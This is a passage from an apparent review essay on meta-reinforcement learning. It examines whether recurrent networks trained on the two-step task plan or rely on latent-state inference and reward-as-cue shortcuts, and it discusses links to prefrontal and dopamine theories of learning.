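Wang and colleagues didn't use the original task partly because planning brings no more reward there than model-free learning. Akam and colleagues simulated a model-free learner and a planner, each with the settings that earned it the most reward. The model-free learner was rewarded on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that made its first choice at random and learned only about the second. The transitions and rewards are so noisy, and the options so similar, that the first choice hardly matters.

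In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) found the same across a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness in choice. A later variant of the task by Dezfouli and Balleine had the same weakness. People who plan in these tasks make an effort that earns them no extra money. Reward training is therefore unlikely to produce planning in them, and Wang and colleagues cite Kool and colleagues for the task changes that made planning worthwhile.

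Akam and colleagues had made similar changes in their "reduced task". Common transitions have a probability of 0.8, there is no second choice, and the two places give a reward with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, which swap every 50 trials. The best model-free learner gets a reward on 59.4% of trials and the best planner on 64.9%. This larger difference makes the task more suitable for animals, which tend to settle for a simple strategy when a complicated one gains them little. But the same changes also make the planner's pattern easier to produce by other means, and Akam and colleagues found three ways to do so.

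### Old values that imitate an interaction

The simplest model-free learner, which updates only the value of the action it chose and doesn't use the transition, showed a clear interaction between reward and transition on the reduced task. This seems impossible because the update after a reward is the same whether the transition was common or rare, so the transition shouldn't affect the learner's next choice.

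The cause lies in the values it already had before the trial. Suppose a is currently the better place, so that A is the correct choice. The probabilities of what follows each choice are these:

| | After choosing A (correct) | After choosing B (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.04 | 0.16 |
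| Rare transition, no reward | 0.16 | 0.04 |

If the learner chose both actions equally often, four out of five rewarded common transitions would follow a correct choice, compared with one out of five rewarded rare transitions. When the learner chooses correctly, it usually has a strong preference for that action from earlier trials. Its incorrect choices tend to come when the two values are close, or when it picks the lower-valued action at random. This earlier preference makes the learner more likely to repeat its choice after a rewarded common transition than after a rewarded rare one, so the stay probability mixes the preference with the effect of the latest trial.

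Researchers usually analyse stay probabilities with a logistic regression, which estimates how much the reward, the transition and their interaction each contribute to staying. To remove the false interaction, Akam and colleagues added a term that an earlier study had proposed, for whether the last choice was correct, meaning the one that usually leads to the better place. The false interaction disappeared, while the interaction in the planner's data shrank by about a third but remained clearly positive. When the rewards drifted instead of swapping between two levels, the term had to reflect how much better one place was than the other.

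Some model-free learners credit the first choice partly with the stored value of the place it led to, and not just with the reward:

$$Q(A)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(A)+\alpha\left[(1-\lambda)V(s_2)+\lambda r\right]$$

Here $s_2$ is the place reached and $\lambda$ sets the mixture. Akam and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, and none of these learners showed a positive interaction after the correction either.

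Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, trace the false interaction to one place staying better than the other for a long time. In one version of the task, the payoffs had a 2 per cent chance of swapping on most trials, and raising this to 20 per cent restored the usual model-free pattern. By that standard, both of Wang and colleagues' versions are vulnerable, because the chance of a swap was only 2.5 per cent per trial in the 2018 version, and the better place didn't change within an episode in the 2016 version.

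Still, this problem probably doesn't explain the networks' choices. It adds an interaction to the model-free learner's tendency to repeat rewarded actions, but the tendency remains, and the networks didn't show it. The prediction errors are also evidence against an ordinary model-free learner. A rule that produces the planner's pattern without planning is a better candidate.

### Why one number is enough

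A planner values each action by the places it might lead to. If $p$ is the probability of a common transition, and $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ are the values of the two places, then

$$Q(A)=p\,V(a)+(1-p)\,V(b)$$

$$Q(B)=(1-p)\,V(a)+p\,V(b)$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$Q(A)-Q(B)=(2p-1)\,\big(V(a)-V(b)\big)$$

The usual choice rule turns this difference into a probability:

$$P(\text{choose }A)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-\beta(2p-1)\big(V(a)-V(b)\big)\right]}$$

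where $\beta$ sets how consistently the agent picks the better option. Feher da Silva and Hare derive the same simplification. The factor $2p-1$ is 0.5 in the 2016 task and 0.6 in the 2018 one, and it never changes. All that varies from trial to trial is the difference between the two places.

A system can therefore reproduce the planner's choices by keeping one number, the value of a minus the value of b, and choosing A when it is positive and B when it is negative. The planner works out that A usually leads to a each time it chooses, whereas the simpler system has a fixed connection from "a is better" to "choose A". Outer learning could build this connection into the weights, because choosing A when a is better earned more reward in every training episode. If A had usually led to b, the same training would have built the opposite connection.

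The fixed connection reflects the transition probabilities in the sense that training would have set it differently under different ones. But the system doesn't need to use an outcome model when it chooses. It couldn't predict where A leads, even though its choices look like those of a system that could.

### The last reward as a cue

The crudest version of this idea needs to remember only where the last trial ended and whether it paid. Akam and colleagues call it reward-as-cue:

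| End of the last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in a | A |
| No reward in a | B |
| Reward in b | B |
| No reward in b | A |

These four entries produce exactly the planner's pattern. When the last trial was A, followed by a rare transition to b and a reward, the rule gives B, which is a switch. Without the reward, it gives A, which is a stay. Correcting for old values makes no difference, because the interaction here comes from the events of the last trial.

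Akam and colleagues let a model-free learner discover the rule by giving it separate values for A and B in each of the four situations, which it updated from reward in the ordinary way. Once learned, these values no longer needed to change when the places swapped, because a reward in a is a reason to choose A both before and after a swap. The agent has then stopped learning and is applying a fixed habit to changing cues, although to an observer it appears to adapt to every swap.

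The habit also yields more reward than the usual kinds of model-free learning. On the reduced task, the last result indicates the better place whichever action was chosen, and it is right 80 per cent of the time within a block, so the habit leads to the correct choice at that rate. This produces a reward on about 61 per cent of trials, compared with 59.4 per cent for the best ordinary model-free learner over the whole task. Outer learning would therefore favour the habit over repeating rewarded actions.

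This rule is about as easy for a recurrent policy as the stay-or-switch rule in the bandit games. The hidden state has to carry the place and reward from one trial into the next, and the weights have to encode a response to each of the four combinations.

### Inferring which place pays

A reward-as-cue agent abandons A after a single unrewarded visit to a, even if the previous ten visits were all rewarded. The latent-state rule corrects this overreaction by combining evidence from many trials. It assumes that one place gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and it tracks a belief state, which is the probability $P$ that a is the better place given everything observed so far.

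After each trial the rule updates $P$ in two steps. The first applies Bayes' theorem to the result:

$$P'=\frac{P\,\ell_a}{P\,\ell_a+(1-P)\,\ell_b}$$

where $\ell_a$ is the probability of that result if a is the better place and $\ell_b$ the probability if b is. The second step allows for a chance $\omega$ that the places have swapped before the next trial:

$$P\leftarrow(1-\omega)\,P'+\omega\,(1-P')$$

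The rule then chooses A if $P$ is above 0.5 and B if it is below, apart from occasional random choices.

Suppose $P$ starts at 0.5 and $\omega$ is 0.05. A reward arrives in a. This result has a probability of 0.8 if a is better and 0.2 if b is, so

$$P'=\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.80$$

and the possibility of a swap lowers it to $0.95\times0.80+0.05\times0.20=0.77$. The rule chooses A. If the next trial ends in a without a reward, the probabilities are reversed:

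$$P'=\frac{0.77\times0.2}{0.77\times0.2+0.23\times0.8}\approx0.456$$

After the swap step, $P$ is 0.46, so the rule slightly favours B. If a second reward had come in a before the miss, $P$ would have risen to 0.89 and then fallen only to 0.65. The rule would then have stayed with A, whereas reward-as-cue would have switched to B.

The rule never uses the transition probabilities. It updates its belief from the place and the result, regardless of which action led there, and it doesn't predict what A will lead to. Yet Akam and colleagues found that it earns about as much as the planner on the reduced task, with no significant difference, and shows nearly the same pattern of choices, whether the analysis covers the last trial or many. Reward training would therefore not favor planning over this rule, which doesn't require the network to compute what lies ahead.

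Akam and colleagues point out that people and monkeys infer latent states of this kind in simpler games where the better option switches. They doubt that the volunteers in most two-step experiments did so, because people can only notice the regularity after several swaps and the task instructions encourage planning. But practice seems to change this. A demanding second task normally disrupts people's model-based choices, but after much additional training it no longer does, and a habit that responds to an inferred state may have replaced planning. Wang and colleagues' 2018 networks each had a million training trials and no instructions, so they had far more opportunity to develop such a habit than any volunteer.

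Whether the latent-state rule counts as model-free depends partly on the definition. Akam and colleagues describe the belief as a form of world model because it represents how the rewards are arranged and how they change. They still distinguish it from model-based control because it doesn't predict the next state from the chosen action. A network with such a belief represents more than the value of its actions, but it lacks the prediction of an action's result that makes the planner's choices goal-directed.

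### Where the rule and the planner part ways

We can tell Akam and colleagues' planner from the latent-state rule by what each learns about the place it didn't just visit. The planner keeps a separate value for each place and updates only the value of the place it just visited. The latent-state rule treats every result as evidence about both places. The table compares them after a reward in place a followed by a miss in either place. The planner's learning rate and starting values are all 0.5.

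| Results so far | Belief that a is better | Planner's $V(a)$ | Planner's $V(b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reward in a | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Reward in a, then miss in a | 0.46 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Reward in a, then miss in b | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

After the unrewarded visit to b, the latent-state rule's belief shifts towards a, raising the implied chance of reward there from 0.66 to 0.73. The planner lowers its value for b but keeps its value for a at 0.75. Both now favour A more than before, so the difference between them is hard to see in their choices.

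The two rules differ in how strongly they react to outcomes. For the latent-state rule, a reward in a and a miss in b are equally strong evidence that a is the better place, since each is four times as likely if it is. For the planner, a reward in a raises $V(a)-V(b)$ by $\alpha(1-V(a))$, while a miss in b raises it by $\alpha V(b)$. Feher da Silva and Hare show that these increases are equal only when the two values add up to 1. The values do so on average when the true payoffs add up to 1, as in both of Wang and colleagues' tasks, but the planner's current values often don't.

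The planner and the latent-state rule sometimes choose differently. Suppose the agent gets three rewards in a and then two in b. The planner's values are 0.94 for a and 0.88 for b, so it still favours A. The latent-state rule counts the rewards in b as evidence against a, so its belief in a falls to 0.41 and it favours B. Such sequences are uncommon and random choices add noise, so detecting the difference takes a lot of data.

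The 2018 paper's analysis of the last five trials doesn't detect this difference. It does exclude reward-as-cue. Under that rule, only the most recent trial affects the next choice, but earlier trials also affected the networks' choices, in the direction expected of a planner. Wang and colleagues write that this pattern in rats rules out an alternative, model-free mechanism. But in Akam and colleagues' simulations, the latent-state rule produced the same gradually fading influence of earlier trials as the planner.

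The match between prediction errors doesn't settle whether the network was planning either. The planner in Wang and colleagues' comparison knew the structure of the task and based its expected rewards on a probability for which place was currently better, rather than on two separate values. A high $r^2$ therefore shows that the network's estimates of future reward closely followed the latent state, which would also be true of a network using the latent-state rule. The training loss also penalises the critic for poor estimates of future reward, and the best estimate available from the history depends on this same probability. The critic's estimates could therefore resemble a planner's however the actor made its choices.

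Akam and colleagues could tell a simulated planner from the latent-state strategy by fitting a full model of each to the choices and comparing how probable each model made them. With ten sessions of 10,000 trials each, the correct model fitted each strategy's data best, but the differences were small, particularly on the original task. They warn that real data sets are much smaller, that no fitted model will match a subject's strategy exactly, and that a subject may mix several strategies. Researchers can run frozen networks for as long as they like, so the amount of data is no obstacle, but the other two difficulties remain.

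There is also a limit that no amount of data removes. The fit distinguishes two ways of learning about places, and a planner could adopt the latent-state rule's way, as Wang and colleagues' comparison planner did. On the reduced task it would set $V(a)=0.2+0.6P$ and $V(b)=0.8-0.6P$. Putting these into the earlier formula with $p=0.8$ gives

$$Q(A)-Q(B)=0.6\times0.6\,(2P-1)=0.36\,(2P-1)$$

This planner looks ahead to the possible results of each action, but its preference depends only on $P$. A system that goes straight from $P$ to a choice, with the right amount of randomness, can match the planner on every trial, including its occasional errors. As long as the transitions stay fixed, we can't tell from the choices in this task which of the two systems made them.

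Akam and colleagues suggest three ways to make the latent-state rule less of a problem: limiting how much practice the subjects get, using recordings of neural activity to work out their strategy, or occasionally reversing the transitions, which breaks the fixed connection between a place and an action. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* describes such recordings from the prefrontal cortex and striatum of two macaques performing a two-step task. Limiting a network's practice would defeat the purpose, because the long training produces the inner learner. But researchers can measure the network's entire hidden state and change the transitions whenever they like.

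## What the hidden state has been found to contain

Researchers can record a network's entire hidden state, but to interpret it they need to know what an ideal player of the same games would remember.

### Uncertainty about which task it is

Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, treat the training problem as one of acting under uncertainty about the current task $w$, such as the two reward probabilities of a bandit. The training procedure draws $w$ from a distribution $p(w)$ and keeps it fixed for the episode. The full state is the pair $(x,w)$, where $x$ is the ordinary state, but the agent observes only $x$. Researchers call this kind of problem a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.

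The agent's experience is evidence about $w$. If $\tau_t$ is the history up to step $t$, and the starting state says nothing about the task, Bayes' theorem gives

$$b_t(w)=p(w|\tau_t)\;\propto\;p(w)\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}P(r_i,x_{i+1}\,|\,x_i,a_i,w)$$

Each factor is the probability, under task $w$, of the reward and next state that followed the agent's action. Tasks under which these events were more likely gain probability at the expense of the others. The formula omits the agent's action probabilities because the agent chooses without seeing $w$, so they would multiply every task's probability by the same amount and cancel out.

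The distribution $b_t$ is the belief state, and an optimal policy needs nothing else from the past. Suppose two different histories end in the same state $x_t$ with the same belief. For any way of playing on from there, the expected total reward is

$$\sum_w b_t(w)\;\mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots\,|\,x_t,w\right]$$

The history affects this sum only through $b_t$, so whatever is best after one history is also best after the other. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic.

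The value of a state and belief under optimal play satisfies

$$V(x,b)=\max_a\sum_w b(w)\sum_{r,x'}P(r,x'|x,a,w)\left[r+\gamma V(x',b')\right]$$

where $b'$ is the belief after seeing $r$ and $x'$. Since the equation includes $b'$, it credits an action for what the agent would learn from it as well as for what it would earn. This is why the eleventh arm was worth visiting first in the game where its reward identified the best arm. The equation reads like instructions for looking ahead, but it only describes the best choices. A system that makes those choices for some other reason satisfies it too.

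The belief can be much simpler than the formula suggests. In a bandit with two independent arms, it is a distribution over every possible pair of reward probabilities, yet four counts determine it: the rewards and misses on the left, and the rewards and misses on the right. If all probabilities were equally likely at the start, an arm with $s$ rewards and $f$ misses has an expected reward of

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

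An agent that has had two rewards and one miss from the left arm, and one miss from the right, estimates the chance of reward as 3/5 on the left and 1/3 on the right. The order of these outcomes doesn't affect the estimates. After 20 trials there are over a trillion possible histories, but only 1,771 possible sets of counts.

Humplik and colleagues note that the agent sometimes needs even less information. If one arm gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, a reward on the left or a miss on the right triples the odds that the left arm is better, while a miss on the left or a reward on the right divides those odds by three. The agent then needs only one number, the count of results favoring the left arm minus the count favoring the right. It could choose the next arm from the sign of that number, but it has to keep the number itself to update it.

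Outer learning maximises reward averaged over tasks drawn from the task distribution. An ideal Bayesian player would maximise the same quantity if its initial beliefs matched that distribution. From this, Ortega and colleagues concluded in 2019 that a fully trained network behaves like the ideal player, which follows if the network can represent the best policy and training finds it. They also claimed that the network carries out the Bayesian updates in its hidden state. That claim needs evidence from inside the network, because the objective rewards only the network's choices.

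### Translating between a network and an ideal player

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), looked for this evidence in tasks simple enough to have a known optimal solution. Ten were prediction tasks, such as estimating the probability that a coin of unknown bias will next land heads, and four were two-armed bandits. Every episode lasted 20 steps. Each network had one LSTM layer, with 32 units for the prediction tasks and 256 for the bandits.

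The researchers measured how far each network's probabilities were from the ideal ones in the prediction tasks. In the bandit tasks, where several policies can be equally good, they compared rewards. Across ten training runs per task, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the ideal players. Runs that differed early in training later converged on the same behaviour.

To compare structure, Mikulik and colleagues gave a network and an ideal player the same sequence of events and recorded the state of each after every step. The ideal player's state was a sufficient statistic, such as the four counts. They then trained a small network to translate one player's states into the other's, and measured two errors. The state error is the distance between the translated states and the real ones. The output error is the change in predictions or in reward when a translated state replaces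 the original. If both errors are small when translating in either direction, the two systems perform equivalent computations.

Translating network activity into the ideal player's statistics produced small errors of both kinds in almost all cases. Translating the ideal player's statistics into network activity sometimes produced a substantial output error. The researchers suspect that the networks keep details that the ideal player discards. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead the ideal player to the same state, but a network may end up in two different states, since training does not penalise it for remembering the order. A translator given only the ideal player's state cannot determine which of those two states the network is in.

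Translating counts into activity was less reliable than translating activity into counts. This matters because translating counts into activity, and letting the network's own output layer act on the result, comes closer to testing whether the counts alone can drive the network's choices. Translating activity into counts tests whether an observer can recover the counts.

In the bandit tasks, the state error was often about as low before training as after it. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to map each history to a different pattern of activity, so it preserves the history without having learned anything. Because the belief is a function of the history, a flexible enough translator can compute it from that activity. Decoding a belief from a hidden state therefore shows that the information is present, but not that training put it in that form or that the network's choices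 depend on it.

The tasks also limit what the results imply about foresight, because no action in any of them affected which state came next. The prediction networks learned to predict because their loss required it, but they were predicting events they could not influence.

### Swapping the memory for a label

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested the belief hypothesis indirectly. They trained an ordinary recurrent agent, whose hidden state persisted across episodes, and a second agent whose hidden state they reset after every episode. From the second episode on, they gave the second agent the identity of the task. They reasoned that if the two agents performed similarly, the first agent's activity must carry a belief about the task.

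The experiments used two games, each with two possible tasks. In a bandit, one arm always gave 1 point and the other gave none, and both agents averaged 9.5 points over ten pulls. In a corridor, the goal was at either the left or the right end. Both agents searched for it in the first episode and went straight to it in the second. The two agents also had similar learning curves.

So the information the ordinary agent carried over was as useful as being told the task. But a single pull or a single visit to the goal reveals the task, so the agent needs only the beliefs "don't know", "left" and "right". In the bandit, the simple strategy of repeating a rewarded choice and switching after a miss also averages 9.5. Alver and Precup didn't compare the hidden state's activity with a belief, and their games couldn't show whether the agent weighs uncertain evidence correctly.

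### The two-step task from the inside

The two-step task does require weighing evidence, and an agent can do well at it by following the latent-state rule, which tracks the probability that one place is the better one. In a 2022 conference abstract, *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar report that the activity of networks trained on this task fell into groups according to the place just reached and whether it gave a reward. Within each group the points formed a curve, and a point's position along the curve roughly matched the network's probability of choosing each action.

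They then fitted four families of rules to the networks' choices: ordinary model-free learning, reward-as-cue, planning and the latent-state rule. Planning and the latent-state rule fitted best, but only the latent-state rule also matched the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial. This match improved with more training.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) give a fuller account in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*. Most of the paper concerns very small networks fitted to the choices of animals and people, but they also trained five 48-unit LSTM networks on the two-step task by advantage actor-critic. Common transitions had a probability of 0.8. The two places gave rewards with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and these reward probabilities swapped with probability 0.025 per trial. The networks earned 0.64 rewards per trial, compared with 0.5 for choosing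 at random and 0.68 for an agent told the right action every time.

The researchers described the network's preference on each trial by a single number, the logit:

$$L(t)=\log\frac{P(\text{choose }A)}{P(\text{choose }B)}$$

They then plotted how much $L$ changed after each kind of event against its value beforehand. Different update rules produce different shapes in this plot. For example, after a reward in place a, the latent-state rule raises a belief of 0.5 that a is better to 0.785, a change of 0.285. It raises a belief of 0.05 only to 0.19, a change of 0.14, because one surprising reward does little to outweigh strong earlier evidence. A planner that learns the value of each place at a fixed rate of 0.5 changes more when the starting value is low. Its value for a rises by 0.25 from 0.5, but by 0.475 from 0.05, because the prediction error is larger.

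The trained network's plot resembled the plot for the latent-state rule. It differed from the plots for two planners that learned place values at a fixed rate, and from those for animals on the same task. Earlier in training, the network's internal representation matched none of the known rules.

This is good evidence about how the network learns which place gives reward. It doesn't rule out a planner that takes its place values from the latent-state belief. But it weakens the case for inferring a planner from planner-like stay probabilities, because a rule that never looks ahead also describes this network well.

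The network didn't match the exact rule perfectly. Under that rule, the current preference and the latest event determine the next preference. In the network, the same preference could change by different amounts after the same event, so the plot showed several parallel curves instead of one. Ji-An and colleagues attribute this to traces of earlier inputs that distort the inference. Mikulik and colleagues had used another method to find the same kind of surplus memory in bandit tasks.

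### What prediction adds

A different training signal might remove any unneeded detail that reward training leaves in the hidden state. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) built an agent whose recurrent network feeds a narrow bottleneck layer. Two decoder networks use the bottleneck's output and the chosen action to predict the next reward and observation. Prediction errors train the recurrent network, while reward trains only a separate policy network that takes the bottleneck's output as input. They compared this agent with a plain one that had the same layers but no decoders, and in which reward trained every layer.

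The researchers ran the translation test on six kinds of task. In the ordinary two-armed bandit, both agents came close to the best possible reward, but the predictive agent's bottleneck matched the ideal belief more closely. The plain agent's bottleneck was just as narrow, so narrowness alone doesn't explain the difference. The same held when the arms' reward probabilities changed over time, and when the agent steered a cart towards a hidden goal. An agent can therefore choose almost perfectly without an internal record that closely matches the ideal belief. Even in the predictive agent, only the bottleneck came close to that belief, and the recurrent layer did not.

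The two agents' rewards differed only in harder tasks. In the Tiger task, one of two doors hides a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can open a door, or take a penalty of 1 to listen for an unreliable hint about where the tiger is. Both agents earned close to the optimal reward in the easier versions, but only the predictive agent did when the tiger moved and the hints were poor. The other hard case was a version of the eleven-armed bandit. The plain agent learned to pull the informative arm first, but didn't use the information consistently. Wang and colleagues' recurrent agent had solved a similar game, so plain agents can sometimes learn to do this.

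The predictive agent also handled some changes better. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on the moving-tiger game with hints that were right 70 per cent of the time, then tested them without further training on hints that were right 80 per cent of the time. The predictive agent averaged −15.94, close to the optimum, and the plain agent averaged −25.56. In the eleven-armed game, they trained both agents with the target always among arms 1 to 5, then moved it to arms 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new version significantly faster, but it did so through further training, so the result provides little evidence about inner learning.

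The researchers tested which part of the design mattered. Letting the reward signal train the recurrent network too didn't improve the match with the ideal belief. Removing a term that limits how much information the bottleneck carries made the match worse in most tasks. They attribute most of the benefit to the prediction loss.

Humplik and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the task, using labels available only during training, and report faster learning and better final performance in a wide range of environments. But in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023), an agent that was not trained to infer the task got more reward than agents that were, including one that learned to reconstruct whole sequences of states and rewards. The tests covered navigation, simulated robots and a memory task in Minecraft, with only three or four training runs each.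 The agent differed from a plain recurrent agent only in having a hypernetwork, a network that computes the policy's weights from the recurrent network's output. A plain agent's poor result may therefore reflect its architecture as much as its lack of a prediction loss.

### From belief to action without looking ahead

Even an agent with a perfect belief about the task needs a way to choose an action based on it. For example, it has to go from "the treasure is probably on the left" to opening a door or listening again. A planner would do this by working out what each option leads to. A fixed mapping in the weights can do it too, and a simple version of the Tiger task shows how.

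Suppose the tiger stays put, each hint is right with probability 0.8, and the game ends when the agent opens a door. Every hint multiplies or divides the odds by four, so the belief depends only on how many more hints favour one side than the other. Consider agents that listen until one side leads by a set number of hints, then open the door that the hints favour:

| Lead required | Chance of opening the tiger's door | Average number of hints | Average total |
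|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0 | −13.0 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 6.6 | 3.0 |

The best rule is to wait for a lead of three before opening the door. A planner with a lead of two can calculate that opening the door is worth 3.5 on average, while listening again and then playing well is worth 6.4, so it listens. A network with the threshold of three built into its weights also listens, but without comparing the two values. Outer learning could have found that threshold because episodes played with other thresholds earned less on average. The comparison between acting now and learning more could therefore have taken place during training, as in the eleven-armed bandit.

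The same could be true of the two-step networks, whose activity encodes something close to a belief about which place gives reward. This belief changes within the episode, and that is enough for fast adaptation even though the mapping from belief to action stays the same.

### Is that an implicit model?

Alver and Precup would say that such a network does contain a model. The Bayesian update needs the probability of each observed event under each task, so they argue that a network that updates its belief accurately must also model the current task's transitions and rewards. They use this argument to explain why Wang and colleagues' network looked model-based on the two-step task even though a model-free algorithm had trained it.

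The argument works for the rewards. In the version with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, an accurate update multiplies the odds that option a is better by four after a reward from a, and divides them by four after a miss. Only those two reward probabilities give both factors. Someone who measured the updates could therefore work out the probabilities, even if no unit in the network represented the number 0.8. It seems reasonable to call this an implicit model of the rewards.

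For the transitions, which are what a planner needs in this task, the argument fails. Let $s$ be the place reached. The probability of an event splits into two parts:

$$P(r,s\,|\,a,w)=P(s|a)\,P(r|s,w)$$

The probability that an action leads to a given place is the same whichever place is currently better, so it cancels from the odds that one place is better than the other. An agent can therefore hold a perfectly accurate belief about which place is better without any information about where its actions lead. If the transitions changed from one episode to the next, this probability would no longer cancel, and the belief would have to include the transitions too.

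*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a paper on how to interpret the performance of AI systems, makes the stronger claim that solving the two-step task requires evaluating the first choice with an internal representation of the transition structure. Yet the latent-state rule earns about as much as the best planner without evaluating the first choice that way. One could count the fixed link from "a is better" to "choose A" as a representation of the transitions because they shaped it during training, but by that standard every policy that succeeds because of the transitions would represent them. We could then learn nothing from the claim about how a particular policy works.

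Other researchers use "model" more narrowly. Wang and colleagues (2016) described a model-based system as one that learns a model of its environment and evaluates actions by looking ahead when it makes a decision. Ji-An and colleagues likewise put Bayesian inference about which place is better in a different family from model-based learning. In this narrower sense, a network with an accurate belief and a fixed mapping from belief to action has no outcome model, because it doesn't use predictions of what an action will lead to.

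Both usages are defensible. The broad one fits because the network has learned real structure, which lets it respond sensibly to sequences of events that never occurred in training. The narrow one is more useful for asking about goals. A system that can predict where A leads could use the prediction for a new purpose, such as getting to place b if that became worthwhile for some other reason. A system with a fixed link from belief to action can use the belief only in the way it was trained to. Both systems contain the belief, so decoding it can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires an intervention, such as altering a planned outcome inside the network and checking whether the choice changes accordingly.

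An agent can contain a predictor without using its predictions to choose actions, so finding one doesn't settle whether the agent has an explicit goal. Kuo and colleagues' agent has decoder networks that predict the next observation and reward from the action taken. But its policy network takes only the bottleneck as input, not those predictions, so deleting the decoders after training would not change the agent's choices.

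## The proposal that the prefrontal cortex learns this way, and its tests

The prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, contains neurons whose activity reflects recent choices, rewards and values. In 2018 Wang and colleagues proposed that this region learns the way their recurrent networks do. If so, a monkey or mouse that adapts within a few trials may be inferring the current state of the task without predicting the results of its actions, as a network with frozen weights can.

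### One learning system that trains another

The theory has three premises, all from earlier research. The first is that the prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with connected parts of the striatum and thalamus, two structures deeper in the brain. This network receives perceptions along with information about recent actions and rewards, and it produces actions and estimates of value. The second is that dopamine, a chemical messenger, carries a reward prediction error that adjusts the network's connections by model-free learning. The third is that animals face a series of related tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that these conditions together are enough for slow learning to create a second, faster learning algorithm in the network's activity. In their account, dopamine drives the slow learning and prefrontal activity carries out the fast learning.

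On the standard account, dopamine drives the fast learning too. An unexpected reward triggers a burst of dopamine, which strengthens the synapses (connections between neurons) in the striatum that led to the action, making the animal more likely to repeat it. But prefrontal neurons seemed to form a complete learning system of their own. Some researchers therefore proposed that the dopamine system handles model-free learning and the prefrontal cortex handles model-based control. Dopamine signals then turned out to reflect the structure of the task, which a purely model-free system would have no information about.

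Wang and colleagues explain this overlap by proposing that the prefrontal network supplies the estimates of future reward used to compute the prediction error. Anything about the task that affects these estimates also affects the prediction error, so a dopamine signal can reflect the task's structure even though it trains the network by a model-free rule.

On the standard account, a single reward changes synapses, and the next choice depends on their new strengths. On the prefrontal theory, the reward instead changes the network's activity, and synaptic change matters mainly over long series of tasks. Preventing synaptic change during a familiar task should therefore stop fast learning if the standard account is right, but not if the prefrontal theory is right.

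### What the simulations reproduced

Besides the volatile bandit, Harlow's problem and the two-step task, Wang and colleagues simulated three other sets of animal experiments, again with frozen weights.

In the experiments behind the first simulation, monkeys chose between two targets on a screen by looking at one of them. The chance of juice at a target grew while the monkey left it alone. In the simulated version it was

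$$p(a)=1-\left[1-p_0(a)\right]^{n(a)+1}$$

where $p_0(a)$ is the target's base chance and $n(a)$ the number of trials since the last visit. A target with a base chance of 0.1 that the monkey has ignored for five trials pays with probability 0.47. That is more than a target with a base chance of 0.4 that it has just chosen, so it pays to visit the poorer target now and then. The monkeys divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards each target had yielded. Neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on its upper outer side, reflected the last choice, its reward, the updated values and the coming choice.

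After training on about 15,000 episodes of this task, the network divided its choices much as the monkeys had, even for base chances left out of training, and its units encoded the same variables. Any network with frozen weights must encode such information in order to adapt, so this is only mild confirmation. But the simulation shows that such activity could drive the monkeys' choices without synapses changing from trial to trial.

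The next simulation concerned a dopamine experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues. Monkeys looked at a target that appeared on the left or the right. One side gave juice, the other gave nothing, and the two swapped without a cue. Suppose the left target has been giving juice, and then the monkey looks at it and gets nothing. A learner that stores a separate value for each target lowers the left target's value and leaves the right target's value unchanged. But the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded strongly to the right target the next time it appeared, before the monkeys had received any juice there since the swap.

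Wang and colleagues' network produced the same effect in its prediction errors. At the start of each trial, its activity fell into one of two clusters, depending on which side was currently rewarded, and after a swap it moved abruptly to the other cluster. When a target appears there is no reward yet, so the prediction error comes entirely from the change in the value estimate. That estimate depends on the cluster, so after the left target fails to give an expected reward, the appearance of the right target produces a positive prediction error. The match with the monkeys was imperfect, because their dopamine neurons responded less to an inferred change than to an experienced one and the network didn't show this difference. Wang and colleagues point out that recordings from the lateral habenula, another brain region, matched the network more closely.

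*Belief state representation in the dopamine system* reports a related effect in mice. The mice trained extensively with two reference amounts of water and then received amounts in between. Their dopamine responses didn't simply rise with the amount, which a belief state can explain. A mouse that takes a medium drop for the small reward gets more than it expected, while one that takes a slightly larger drop for the large reward gets less. A model that computed prediction errors from belief states fitted the responses well. Neither this experiment nor the one with monkeys shows how the animals learned to infer which task state they were in, so both fit any theory in which a belief about the task reaches the dopamine system.

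The last of the three simulations modelled experiments that altered dopamine directly. Stopper and colleagues gave rats a choice between a lever with a guaranteed small reward and one with a large reward that came either 50 or 12.5 per cent of the time. The rats chose the risky lever less often when the researchers suppressed dopamine just as the large reward arrived, and more often when the researchers triggered dopamine after that lever gave no reward. On the standard account, these false dopamine signals had changed the rats' synapses.

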